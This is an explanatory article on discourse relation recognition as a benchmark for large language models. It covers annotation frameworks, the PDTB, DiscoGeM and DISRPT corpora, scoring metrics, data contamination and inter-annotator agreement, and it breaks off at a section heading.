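# Discourse relation recognition as a test of language understanding in large language models

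## What discourse relations are and what the task asks

A discourse relation is a link in meaning between two stretches of text. For example, one may give the cause of the other, contrast with it, or add detail to it. Discourse relation recognition is the task of naming that link. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, first used the task to build programs that analyse text. They now also use it to test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

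Almost any reader of the sentences "Mary lost her keys. She could not enter her office." takes the first event to be the cause of the second. In *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) give this pair with "therefore" at the start of the second sentence, and point out that a reader can infer the same causal relation without the word. When the writer leaves out "therefore", which signals the relation explicitly, the reader has to work it out from what people generally know about keys and locked doors.

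The two stretches of text are the arguments of the relation, Arg1 and Arg2. The term comes from logic, where a predicate takes arguments. A connective is a word or phrase that can mark a relation. *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation* (Prasad, Webber and Joshi, 2014) draws connectives from four grammatical classes: subordinating conjunctions such as "because" and "although", coordinating conjunctions such as "but", prepositional phrases such as "as a result", and adverbs such as "however". A relation marked by a connective is explicit, and one that the reader must infer without a connective is implicit. The relation in the pair about Mary is explicit when "therefore" is present and implicit when it is left out.

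The numbering of the arguments depends on grammar, not on the order of events. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007) uses Arg2 for the argument grammatically bound to the connective and Arg1 for the other. In "Mary could not enter her office because she had lost her keys", Arg2 is "she had lost her keys". When there is no connective, Arg1 is the earlier sentence.

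Connectives help a reader identify a discourse relation, but they can be ambiguous. "Since" can mean "because" or "from that time on", and in the Wall Street Journal articles that Prasad, Webber and Joshi studied, about half of its unmodified uses were about time. "So" can mark a result or strengthen an adjective, as in "so short". Other phrases can also signal a relation when there is no connective. For example, a sentence that opens with "One reason is" signals a cause, and the annotators put such cases in a separate category.

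### Three ways of labelling a text

A framework is a theory of discourse with its own units, labels and rules for annotators. Most of the work on language models uses one of three frameworks.

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, and the name also refers to the style of annotation that began with it. Annotators treat each relation separately. They mark its two arguments and the connective, then choose a sense, which is the label for the relation, from a hierarchy that runs from broad classes to fine distinctions. If there is no connective, they first insert one that would fit. In the Mary example, they might insert "so" and then choose Contingency.Cause.Result. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes the corpus, uses the same label in its *Sample annotation of explicit relations* for a deal in Congress that opened the way to a higher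 minimum wage. PDTB annotation does not specify how individual relations combine into the structure of a whole article.

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) is about that combination. An RST analyst joins neighbouring spans into larger spans until one tree covers the text, and usually marks one of the joined spans as the nucleus, the part more central to the writer's purpose, and the other as the satellite. The RST site's *Introduction to RST* has separate labels for a satellite that gives the cause of the nucleus and one that gives its result. The label for Mary's case therefore depends on the writer's point. If the point is that she was stuck outside, the lost keys are the satellite and the relation is Non-volitional Cause, because nobody lost the keys on purpose. If the point is that she lost the keys, the relation is Non-volitional Result.

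Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) comes from formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning. It represents a discourse as a graph in which one utterance can connect to several earlier ones. Lascarides and Asher, in *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory*, give a short dialogue in which A says that Max owns several classic cars, B denies it, and A answers that Max owns two 1967 Alfa spiders. That answer both corrects B and elaborates A's first remark. Relations in SDRT also have logical consequences. Reading "Max fell. John pushed him." as an Explanation implies that the push came before the fall. For Mary, the relation would be Result, from the first sentence to the second.

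Other frameworks exist. *DiscoExplorer* (2026), a search tool for labelled corpora, covers five: these three, an extended form of RST, and discourse dependencies.

### The task and its scores

The task is usually classification. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026) describes the goal as predicting the relation that connects two arguments. For example, the input might be Arg1 ("Mary lost her keys") and Arg2 ("She could not enter her office"). The possible labels might be the four broadest PDTB senses: Contingency (causes and conditions), Comparison (contrasts and concessions), Expansion (additions, examples and details) and Temporal. The output is one label, here Contingency, and the scorer checks it against the annotators' choice. People do not always agree on the label, which limits how much any score can mean.

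The model does not have to find the two arguments, because someone has already marked where each begins and ends. In another version of the task, the model supplies the missing connective instead of a label. One item in *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, splits a sentence into "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City", and the right answer is "in order".

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model picks the right label. Its weakness is that some relations are far more common than others. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the pairs with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

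F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a test has ten pairs: six Contingency, two Expansion, one Comparison and one Temporal. Model A answers "Contingency" every time, so its accuracy is 60%. Its precision on Contingency is 6/10 and its recall is 6/6, which gives an F1 of 0.75, but its F1 on each of the other three labels is zero. Model B also has an accuracy of 60%. It gets three of the Contingency pairs right and labels the other three Expansion. It gets one Expansion pair right and labels the other Contingency, and it gets the Comparison and Temporal pairs right.

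| | Pairs in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on Contingency | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F1 on Expansion | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| F1 on Comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 on Temporal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% |

The two models have the same accuracy, although only one of them needs to read the text. Macro-F1 also has a drawback, because it can depend on very few items. If model B had labeled its one Temporal pair as Contingency, its accuracy would have dropped to 50%, but its macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.73 to 0.47.

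Real test sets are lopsided in the same way. In the PDTB test data that Yung and colleagues used, 384 implicit relations were labeled Cause and only 14 were labeled Condition. Always answering "Cause" on the 14-label task gave an accuracy of 27.75% and a macro-F1 of 3.04%. With only the four broad labels, always answering "Conjunction", which falls under Expansion, gave 47.44% accuracy and 15.75% macro-F1. A program can therefore get nearly half the answers right on the four-way task without reading the text.

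Researchers apply models to the task in two main ways, prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, they ask the model in ordinary language and leave its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. The prompt usually lists the possible labels and may include a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). In fine-tuning, they train the weights further on labelled pairs, often thousands of them. Many fine-tuned systems use an encoder model such as RoBERTa, which is much smaller than a chatbot's model and does not write text. It processes the whole input at once and turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides. A small classifier then converts those numbers into a score for every label.

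Fine-tuning and prompting produce different kinds of evidence. A fine-tuned model has learned from examples how the PDTB's annotators distinguish relations such as Cause and Level-of-detail, and part of its score reflects that familiarity. A prompted model might understand a passage and still lose points because it distinguishes the relations differently.

### Why the task might test understanding

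The task is arguably more than a labelling exercise because the answer often lies in neither sentence alone. Lascarides and Asher compare "Max fell. John helped him up." with "Max fell. John pushed him." Neither pair has a connective, but John helps Max up after the fall, whereas the push causes it. Similarly, if the second sentence about Mary were "She had left them on a bus", it would explain the loss instead of reporting its result.

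Recognizing a discourse relation often requires world knowledge. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair "I prefer Dubai to New York. I hate snowy winters." The text doesn't describe the weather in either city, but a reader who knows that New York gets snow and Dubai does not will see the second sentence as a reason for the first, and will expect "because" rather than "although".

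But general knowledge is not enough either, because the relation depends on the surrounding text as well as on the two arguments. Lascarides and Asher put Max's fall and John's push into a longer story, in which John first hits Max on the back of the neck and Max ends up rolling over the edge of a cliff. General knowledge alone would lead readers to think the push caused the fall, but the blow already explains it, so they take the push to come afterwards.

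The relation can also determine what the sentences mean. In another of their examples, taken from the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, John can open Bill's safe, and "he" will soon have to get the combination changed. Readers take "he" to be Bill because the second sentence then follows from the first. A program that missed the relation could easily take "he" to be John.

The task is probably demanding on the right items, but a single correct label is weak evidence of understanding. Brubaker and colleagues note that early systems tried to capture world knowledge by pairing each word in one argument with each word in the other and learning which pairs went with which relation. Such a system might label the Mary example correctly from "lost" and "could not" without representing anything about keys or doors. A program that always answered "Cause" would also label it correctly.

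### Four meanings of "understanding"

Researchers who say that a model does or does not understand discourse relations can mean at least four different things, and a model could succeed at one and fail at another.

A model is usually said to understand a discourse relation if it names the relation correctly. Li and Carenini (2025) use correct answers to approximate understanding in *BeDiscovER*, a benchmark that covers 52 datasets, but acknowledge that these give only indirect evidence of what a model knows. Correctness has the great advantage of being easy to measure across many models and languages, but this approach counts any shortcut to the right label as understanding.

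In a more demanding sense, understanding a relation means being able to infer what follows from it. Someone who hears "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables without knowing what a wug is. Brubaker and colleagues built their test from such sentences. They used invented words so that a model has to rely on the connective instead of facts about real vegetables. This reverses the usual task, in which knowledge of the world helps the model pick the connective. A model could be good at choosing between "because" and "although" in familiar settings and still fail to infer anything from them in a new one.

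Understanding can also mean giving consistent answers. If Mary could not get in because she lost her keys, then her not getting in was a result of losing them, and the two facts do not contrast. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Discursive Socratic Questioning*, ask a model about reason, result and contrast in the same passage. In their opening example, someone complains that sellers keep changing their prices, which is very frustrating. The model agrees that the price changes are a reason for the frustration, which would earn it full marks on a test with only that question. But it also agrees that the two contrast, and denies that the frustration is a result of the price changes.

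The last meaning concerns what happens inside the model. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) use the words "Bob is hungry" with two possible endings. After "so" the model should choose "he goes to the canteen", and after "but" it should choose "the canteen is closed". They record the model's internal values on the "so" version and copy some of them into a run on the "but" version. If copying the values along one connection pushes the answer back towards Bob going to the canteen, that connection helps cause the choice. They call the set of connections that matter most a circuit. This is evidence about how a model reaches an answer, which scores cannot provide. However, it comes from cases where the experimenters swap one connective for another, and the plain version of Mary's story has no connective to swap.

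## The labelled texts behind the benchmarks

Almost every score for discourse relation recognition depends on labels that people gave to real texts, so it matters who those people were, what they were reading and which labels they could choose from. *Fine-Grained Evaluation for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) describes the PDTB as the largest and most widely used benchmark for the task.

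### Inserting a connective, then choosing a sense

PDTB annotators label an implicit relation by inserting a connective that would fit and then choosing the sense it expresses. *GDTB* (2024) describes a newer corpus of varied English texts annotated in the same style, and it counts a relation as implicit only if a reader can supply a connective that the writer left out. If two readings seem right, the annotator can record both.

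In "Mary could not enter her office. She had lost her keys," an annotator might insert "because" between the sentences and choose the label Contingency.Cause.Reason. Contingency, at Level 1, covers causes, conditions and purposes. Level 2 narrows this to Cause, and Reason, at Level 3, means that Arg2 gives the cause. If the two sentences were reversed, the label would be Contingency.Cause.Result.

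In the current version of the corpus, Level 3 records only direction, so symmetrical senses have no Level 3 label. For example, if one sentence contrasts with another, the second also contrasts with the first, so the label stops at Comparison.Contrast. Yung and colleagues count 36 sense labels in the whole hierarchy.

Starting with a connective makes annotators put their reading into ordinary English before they think about labels. They still have to choose a sense, because a connective like "while" can mean that two events contrast or just that they happen at the same time.

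Some neighbouring sentences have a link that no connective can express. If the second sentence only says more about a person or thing in the first, annotators label the link EntRel, for "entity relation". They use the label Hypophora for a question followed by its answer. Both are separate types of relation, and studies of implicit relations normally leave them out.

### What changed between PDTB 2.0 and 3.0

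PDTB 2.0 came out in 2008 with a little over 40,000 relations. Its successor, *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019), has more than 53,000. Most of the new relations hold inside a single sentence (Prasad, Webber and Lee, *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*, 2018). For version 2.0, annotators looked for implicit relations only between adjacent sentences in a paragraph and between clauses separated by a colon or semicolon, so they gave no label to a sentence such as "Banks need a competitive edge to sell their products." For version 3.0, they inserted "if", as in "if they are to sell their products", and labelled the relation Condition.

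The PDTB 3.0 annotators also added implicit relations between clauses that a connective already joins. In "That deadline has been extended once and could be extended again", the word "and" marks a Conjunction, but a reader can also infer a "so" after the first clause, which the annotators recorded as a second relation.

The label for that inferred "so" is Result+Belief. One extension does not cause another, but it gives the writer grounds for believing that another is possible. PDTB 2.0 had separate "pragmatic" senses for cases like this, whereas PDTB 3.0 adds a feature, +Belief or +Speech-act, to an ordinary sense. Several other senses changed as well:

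| PDTB 2.0 | PDTB 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Restatement | Level-of-detail |
| Alternative | Disjunction |
| Chosen alternative (Level 3) | Substitution (Level 2) |
| List | Dropped, because it was not distinguishable from Conjunction |
| No equivalent | Purpose, Manner, Similarity, Negative condition |

Prasad, Webber and Lee converted most of the PDTB 2.0 labels to PDTB 3.0 automatically and reviewed by hand those where one old sense could become several new ones. Because the items and the senses changed, scores on the two versions are not comparable. A model might do worse on PDTB 3.0 simply because it has to recognize Purpose and Manner, which were not in PDTB 2.0.

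### Why studies use 4, 11 or 14 classes

The Wall Street Journal articles are divided into numbered sections, and researchers usually test on sections 21 and 22. Many call these two sections the Ji test set, after a 2015 paper by Yangfeng Ji and Jacob Eisenstein that used the same split.

Studies differ in how many labels they allow. Those with four classes use Level 1, and those with 11 or 14 use Level 2. The usual number at Level 2 is 11 for PDTB 2.0 and 14 for PDTB 3.0. Yung and colleagues kept the 14 senses that had more than ten examples in the test sections. The number of classes affects how hard the test is. A model that mistakes an example (Instantiation) for a detail (Level-of-detail) loses a point with 14 classes but not with four, because both senses fall under Expansion at Level 1.

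Their test set has 1,463 implicit relations. Of these, 67 have two labels, and the other 1,396 divide up as follows:

| Level 1 | Total | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 639 | Conjunction 236, Level-of-detail 208, Instantiation 123, Equivalence 30, Substitution 25, Manner 17 |
| Contingency | 471 | Cause 384, Purpose 59, Cause+Belief 14, Condition 14 |
| Comparison | 149 | Concession 96, Contrast 53 |
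| Temporal | 137 | Asynchronous 102, Synchronous 35 |

Cause, Conjunction and Level-of-detail together account for more than half of the test set. The five rarest senses cover only 100 relations, about 7% of the set, but they make up more than a third of macro-F1 because it weights all 14 labels equally. The set has only 14 examples of Condition, so one more correct answer there can raise macro-F1 by up to about a percentage point. Yung, Suresh and colleagues warn in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) that F1 scores on such rare classes are unlikely to be statistically significant. Small differences in macro-F1 between two models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

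### DiscoGeM: ten readers for each item

The PDTB mostly gives one label per relation, chosen by trained annotators. DiscoGeM, another English corpus, has answers for each item from about ten crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and need no knowledge of discourse relations. Its texts come from European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia and novels. Version 1.5 has about 6,300 items, according to *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026).

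Untrained people struggle to choose from a long list of senses, so DiscoGeM's workers never see their names. In the two-step procedure that Yung and colleagues describe, a worker first reads two consecutive sentences and types a word or phrase that links them. If the worker types "however", which could mark either a contrast or a concession, the program then offers a short list of less ambiguous phrases, such as "in contrast" and "despite". The worker's choice determines the sense. Workers can also answer that the two sentences have no direct relation.

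Keeping every answer preserves readings that a single label would discard, as Yung, Ignatev and colleagues argue with an example from the corpus. In the first sentence, the planet will not have enough room for two factions that both want to dominate it. The second is "One of them must give way." If "must" means that one faction is bound to give way, the second sentence is a result of the first. If it means that one ought to, the second sentence is closer to a judgement.

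Items with more than one sense are common in DiscoGeM. In a test set of 1,252 items that Yung and colleagues used, 909 had at least two senses with two or more votes each. Only 67 of the 1,463 PDTB relations had a second label. This difference probably comes more from the annotation method than from the texts, since ten independent readers will produce alternatives that one annotator might not think of.

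DiscoGeM follows the PDTB's senses, so researchers can train a model on one corpus and test it on the other. If the score falls, the cause is hard to identify. A model trained on financial news may do worse on novels and parliamentary speeches, but Yung, Suresh and colleagues point out that crowdworkers and trained annotators may also have applied the senses differently. The items differ too. DiscoGeM covers only pairs of whole sentences, and only seven senses, which did not include Purpose or Condition, had more than ten examples in its test set.

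### DISRPT 2025: one set of labels for 38 datasets

DISRPT is a series of shared tasks, competitions where research teams build systems for the same data. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, whose relation task covers 38 datasets in 16 languages, including Basque, Thai and Nigerian Pidgin. The datasets follow six frameworks: PDTB, RST, an extended form of RST, SDRT, discourse dependencies and an ISO standard for discourse annotation.

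The organisers had already put these corpora into a common format, in which each line gives two arguments and the label for their relation. But the data from the 2023 edition still had 306 different labels, and the frameworks shared almost none of them, which made it difficult to train one model on all the corpora. For 2025, five discourse experts mapped the labels to 17 classes and checked that these classes also fitted the new datasets. The descriptions below follow the definitions that *DiscoTrack* gives to models.

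| Class | What one argument does in relation to the other |
|---|---|
| Alternation | Offers an option that excludes the other |
| Attribution | Gives the source of the other's content |
| Cause | Gives the cause or result of the other |
| Comment | Expresses an opinion about the other |
| Concession | Seems incompatible with the other, though both hold |
| Condition | States what the other depends on |
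| Conjunction | Continues with a further point |
| Contrast | Presents an opposing idea |
| Elaboration | Adds detail |
| Explanation | Justifies or supports the other |
| Frame | Sets the scene |
| Mode | Says how something happens |
| Organization | Introduces or structures parts of the text |
| Purpose | Gives the goal of an action |
| Query | Asks a question or raises a problem that the other resolves |
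| Reformulation | Restates the other in different words |
| Temporal | Happens before, after or at the same time |

Some relations are separated by fine distinctions. *DiscoTrack* illustrates the difference between Cause and Explanation with two sentences that both contain "because". In the Cause example, Kim fell because Mary pushed her. In the Explanation example, a hat will fit because the speaker has had the same one before, which is a reason for believing it will fit. PDTB 3.0 would treat the second example as a kind of Cause with the Belief feature.

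The mapping drops some distinctions that individual corpora make. Temporal covers both simultaneous and successive events, because some datasets never distinguished them and the organisers would have had to annotate those datasets again. Condition covers both "if" and "unless". Only a separate column, which records the direction of the relation, distinguishes a cause from a result. Braud and colleagues say that the mapping is not completely satisfying, but they consider it necessary for comparing frameworks.

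The corpora also differ despite their shared labels. Only eight datasets use all 17 classes. RST annotators treat a statement and the words identifying its source as two arguments joined by Attribution, whereas PDTB annotators do not count this as a relation. The number of relations in a text also depends heavily on the framework. DISRPT includes the same 255 documents from the English corpus GUM twice, with 30,747 relations in the extended form of RST and 13,879 in PDTB-style annotation.

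Even the same class can be used slightly differently in different corpora, as Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*. Their system won the relation task, and its input included the name of the corpus. A high DISRPT score therefore probably partly measures familiarity with the habits of each group of annotators.

Results on 17 classes also may not be comparable, because papers use different sets of 17. Before Braud and colleagues made their set, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) had mapped the 2023 data to a different one to study what models represent internally. Braud and colleagues took ideas from that set but changed its groupings. For example, they separated "joint" and "list" relations from alternatives and from headings and summaries, all of which had been in one class. They also added Query and kept Contrast apart from Concession. The 17 classes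 that Yung, Ignatev and colleagues use for DiscoGeM are PDTB senses at Level 2.

### What BeDiscovER and DiscoTrack contain

Two recent benchmarks for large language models take their relation questions from these corpora. BeDiscovER, by Li and Carenini, has five tasks:

- **Discourse markers:** the model identifies what "just" or "otherwise" is doing in a sentence.
- **Temporal reasoning:** it puts events in order or calculates with dates and times.
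- **Relation recognition:** it chooses one of the 17 DISRPT classes for two marked arguments.
- **Sentence ordering:** it restores the order of shuffled sentences from scientific abstracts, stories or film plots.
- **Dialogue parsing:** it finds which utterances connect to each other and labels each link.

The relation task uses all 38 DISRPT datasets, but only 8,757 of their 43,716 test items, because the full set is so large. Besides the two arguments, the prompt gives the surrounding text, the language, the framework, the name of the corpus and the direction of the relation. Two of the three dialogue corpora, STAC and the Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus, also appear in the relation task, but in dialogue parsing the model has to find the links itself.

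*DiscoTrack* covers 12 languages and has 11 tasks, three of which concern discourse relations. Relation classification has 500 items in each language, and the model chooses from the 17 classes. The prompt, unlike BeDiscovER's, tells the model to ignore the direction of the relation. In another task, which covers nine languages, the model has to put curly brackets around any connectives in a sentence.

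The remaining task is to supply a missing connective, as PDTB annotators do before they choose a sense. Sometimes the right answer is that no connective fits, as between "Leah" and "She snoozing on the floor?" This task covers seven languages. The items for all three tasks come from DISRPT and other PDTB-style corpora, although licences prevented the use of some datasets. The classification task also leaves out relations with more than one label, which probably makes it cleaner than real text.

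### Scores that mix explicit and implicit relations

DISRPT's relation task includes both explicit and implicit relations. Ju and colleagues illustrate this with two examples from GUM. In "I bought it because it was funny", the connective "because" marks the relation. In the other, a speaker who is not hungry finds it hard to think about food, and the reader has to supply the "because". Both kinds of relation count equally towards the score. BeDiscovER's relation task and DiscoTrack's classification task inherit the same mixture.

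| Test | Relations | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| PDTB implicit test sets | Implicit only | Usually 4, 11 or 14 senses |
| DiscoGeM | Implicit only | PDTB senses |
| DISRPT 2025 | Explicit and implicit | 17 classes |
| BeDiscovER, relation recognition | Explicit and implicit | 17 classes |
| DiscoTrack, relation classification | Explicit and implicit | 17 classes |
| DiscoTrack, connective prediction | Implicit only | A connective, or none |

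The share of relations that are explicit varies greatly between corpora. The English PDTB has 26,048 connectives and 47,792 relations, which suggests that slightly more than half are explicit. The Thai corpus in DISRPT has 10,864 connectives and 10,861 relations, so nearly every relation must be explicit. This helps explain why the best system in the competition labelled 97% of the Thai relations correctly. Li and Carenini also attribute the high Thai scores in their benchmark to the corpus's many explicit connectives.

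A DISRPT score of 70% and a PDTB implicit score of 60% do not show that the first model is better. The classes and the texts differ, and the first model may have got many of its points on relations marked by words like "because". To compare the two models, researchers would need to score the implicit relations in DISRPT separately. This is easy for the PDTB-style corpora because they record whether each relation is implicit, but many of the other corpora do not.

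### Whether models have already seen the answers

Language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web. A test loses much of its value if its answers were in the model's training text, a problem researchers call data contamination. For discourse relations, it matters whether the model has seen the labels or only the texts.

A model trained on a Wall Street Journal article has not necessarily been trained on the PDTB's labels for it, because the annotations are in separate files that the LDC distributes under a licence. Training on the article alone could still help a little, for instance if the model can recall the text that came next. Exposure to the labels is a greater concern. Research papers and annotation manuals print many examples with their senses, and Yung and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of models such as ChatGPT may have included discourse relation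 labels. Familiarity with what the PDTB means by "Concession" is a fair advantage, much like having read the manual, but recalling the label of a test item is an unfair one.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on the test texts. Li and Carenini note that many of their datasets are public and that companies do not disclose their training data, so a good score could reflect either reasoning or memory. Because such contamination generally raises scores, it casts more doubt on claims that a model understands discourse relations than on claims that it does not.

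One response is to use newer data. Li and Carenini deliberately included recent datasets, among them the 2025 version of DISRPT. *DiscoTrack* similarly argues that the new datasets and labels in DISRPT 2025 appeared after the training data for the models it tested was collected. It adds that the models' modest scores suggest they had not memorized the answers.

These are good reasons to doubt that the models had memorized whole test sets, but they do not rule out partial contamination. Many of the new labels were produced by mapping a text's original label to one of 17 classes, so a model that had memorized the original could often infer the new one. A model could also have memorized a small share of the answers and still scored low. Newly annotated texts protect against contamination better than familiar texts with new labels.

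Fine-tuned systems can also have a contamination problem, because some corpora share texts. The PDTB and the main English RST corpus both contain Wall Street Journal articles, and in earlier editions of DISRPT a test article in one could be a training article in the other. This became a serious problem in 2025, when the organisers required each team to train a single model on all the datasets. Braud and colleagues solved it by dividing the articles in the same way for both corpora. The new PDTB test set contains the RST corpus's test articles and all of sections 21 and 22, which were added because earlier studies had tested on them. It has 180 files, compared with 91 in the 2023 edition, so even the PDTB portion of DISRPT 2025 differs from the usual PDTB test. The organisers also included six datasets with no training portion, such as TED talks and abstracts of COVID-19 research, to test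 systems on unfamiliar material.

New data gives only temporary protection. The organisers published DISRPT 2025 in November 2025 and put its data on GitHub, so models trained on later text may have seen it.

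## How far people agree, and how answers are scored

A model's score records how often its labels match people's labels, so its meaning depends on how often people match each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Two annotators would agree on some items even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

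Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Suppose Ann and Ben each label 20 pairs of sentences as Cause or Conjunction:

| | Ben: Cause | Ben: Conjunction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Cause | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ann: Conjunction | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Ann and Ben agree on 14 of the 20 pairs, or 70%. Ann chooses Cause 50% of the time and Ben 60%. If they chose independently at those rates, both would choose Cause on 30% of pairs (0.5 × 0.6) and both would choose Conjunction on 20% (0.5 × 0.4). Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

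Now suppose the texts contain far more causes. Ann and Ben both choose Cause on 13 pairs, both choose Conjunction on one, and disagree on six, with each choosing Cause on three of those. Raw agreement is still 70%, but each now chooses Cause 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 68% and kappa falls to 0.06. Statisticians call this kappa's paradox, and some use the statistic AC1 instead, which is less sensitive to uneven label frequencies.

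### Agreement between experts

In their work on prompting, Yung and colleagues cite kappas of 0.58 and 0.47 for agreement between experts labelling implicit relations. The two original studies used different languages, labels and procedures, and neither used the PDTB.

The 0.58 comes from Hoek, Scholman and Sanders (2021), in *Is there less annotator agreement when the discourse relation is underspecified?* Two of them, both expert annotators, labelled 350 relations from English TED talks, including 100 implicit ones. They had no special training on TED talks and did not discuss cases while labelling. Their framework builds each label from a few basic choices, such as whether the relation is causal or additive, positive or negative, and objective or subjective. Two labels counted as a match only if they agreed on every choice.

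| Connective | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| in addition | 82% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| even though | 78% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| and | 74% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| but | 58% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| none (implicit) | 66% | 0.58 | 0.64 |

A kappa of 0.58 appears three times in the table, with raw agreement of 66%, 74% and 78%. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 19% for the implicit relations and 48% for "even though". It was lower for the implicit relations because the experts used a wider variety of labels on them. Kappa is therefore the same for implicit relations and "even though", although both of the other measures were lower for implicit relations.

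The experts sometimes disagreed even when a connective was present. They agreed least when it was "but", and often could not settle whether it marked a contrast or a concession. In one example, the US government condemns torture, but some people think the worst criminals deserve it. The speaker may be setting two opinions side by side (a contrast), or may find the second surprising given the first (a concession).

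Implicit relations are also hard to label because two relations can hold at once and the text doesn't indicate which one to choose. Hoek and colleagues give the example "Prudent investing and finance theory aren't subordinate to sustainability. They're compatible." Both "because" and "instead" fit between the sentences.

The kappa of 0.47 comes from *Explicit and Implicit Discourse Relations in the Prague Discourse Treebank* (Zikánová, Mírovský and Synková, 2019), in which two annotators labelled the same 12 documents (233 sentences) of Czech journalism from the 1990s. Their agreement on where there was an implicit relation was only 0.54, measured as F1. Where both saw a relation, they gave it the same label 57.7% of the time, and the kappa covers only those cases.

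Multiplying the scores for the two steps gives an F1 of about 0.31 for finding the same implicit relation and labelling it the same way. For explicit relations, it is about 0.65. Most tests of language models skip the step of finding the relation, so 57.7% is the fairer comparison for a model's accuracy.

People also agree less when the labels are finer. For implicit relations in a Turkish corpus, Zikánová and colleagues cite kappas of 0.52 at the broadest level, 0.43 at the middle level and 0.34 at the finest. Their own Czech labels correspond to the finest level.

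The available evidence suggests that two experts disagree on roughly a third to two fifths of items, though it comes from only two pairs of annotators. The experts in Hoek and colleagues' paper disagreed on 34% of the implicit relations, and the Czech annotators disagreed on 42%. In their 2026 paper on human label variation, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues give a figure of about 44% and credit it to Hoek and colleagues, whose paper does not contain it.

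The PDTB records far less ambiguity than this, with two senses for only 4.9% of its implicit relations (Costa and Kosseim, 2025, *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning*). If experts disagree about the PDTB's Wall Street Journal articles anywhere near as often as they do about TED talks, many items must have a single label that another expert would not have chosen, and a model that gives the other expert's answer gets no credit.

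Combining the votes of untrained readers seems to work about as well as asking a second expert. Yung and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.55 between DiscoGeM's combined crowd labels and expert labels. The labels also depend on the task crowdworkers are given. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compares two methods on the same 1,200 implicit relations and finds that each has its own biases. Workers either insert a connective, as in DiscoGeM, or write a question and answer that link the two arguments.

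### Why readers disagree

Both readings are often reasonable. *Incorporating Annotator Uncertainty into Representations of Discourse Relations* (2023) gives an example from the European Parliament. A speaker says that 80% of the EU's inhabitants live in cities, and then that most jobs, companies and centres of education are there. These could be two separate facts about cities (Conjunction), or the jobs and companies could be there because the people are (Result).

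In DiscoGeM, an average item received about ten votes, spread over 6.3 different labels at the finest level of the sense hierarchy. To find out why, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues examined by hand all 300 labels that the same three workers had given to 100 items.

| Finding | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Same label as at least one other worker | 35% |
| Different because the text is ambiguous | 31% |
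| Different because the worker missed a cue or relied on a different one | 5% |
| Different because the sentences are complex | 10% |
| Different because of an error | 11% |
| Different because of the design of the task | 8% |

In one ambiguous item from a novel, a man lowers a window. In the next sentence, heavy rain is now falling and he gestures in annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker chose Concession, because the man opened the window despite the rain. Another chose Synchronous, because the rain and the gesture happened at the same time. The workers had focused on different parts of the second sentence, and neither was wrong.

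Other differences arose because some items were difficult. In another item, the first sentence contrasts the effects of an event on the narrator and on a character called Maxime. The second begins "After what happened, I was never the same". The relation between the two sentences is a contrast, but one worker labelled it Asynchronous, apparently because of "after", which only orders events within the second sentence.

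The task design affected workers' answers when the connective for the right sense was awkward. In a speech to the European Parliament, for example, Condition was a reasonable reading, but the phrase that stood for it did not fit the sentence well, which discouraged workers from choosing it.

By this analysis, genuine ambiguity accounts for nearly half of the disagreement (31 of 65 percentage points), and errors and difficult sentences account for another 21 points. The boundaries between these categories are uncertain because the researchers had to infer what each worker was thinking from the labels alone, and all the labels came from three people. Still, two readers can disagree because the text supports both readings or because one of them misread it, and an agreement score does not distinguish between these cases.

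### Scoring a model against a split vote

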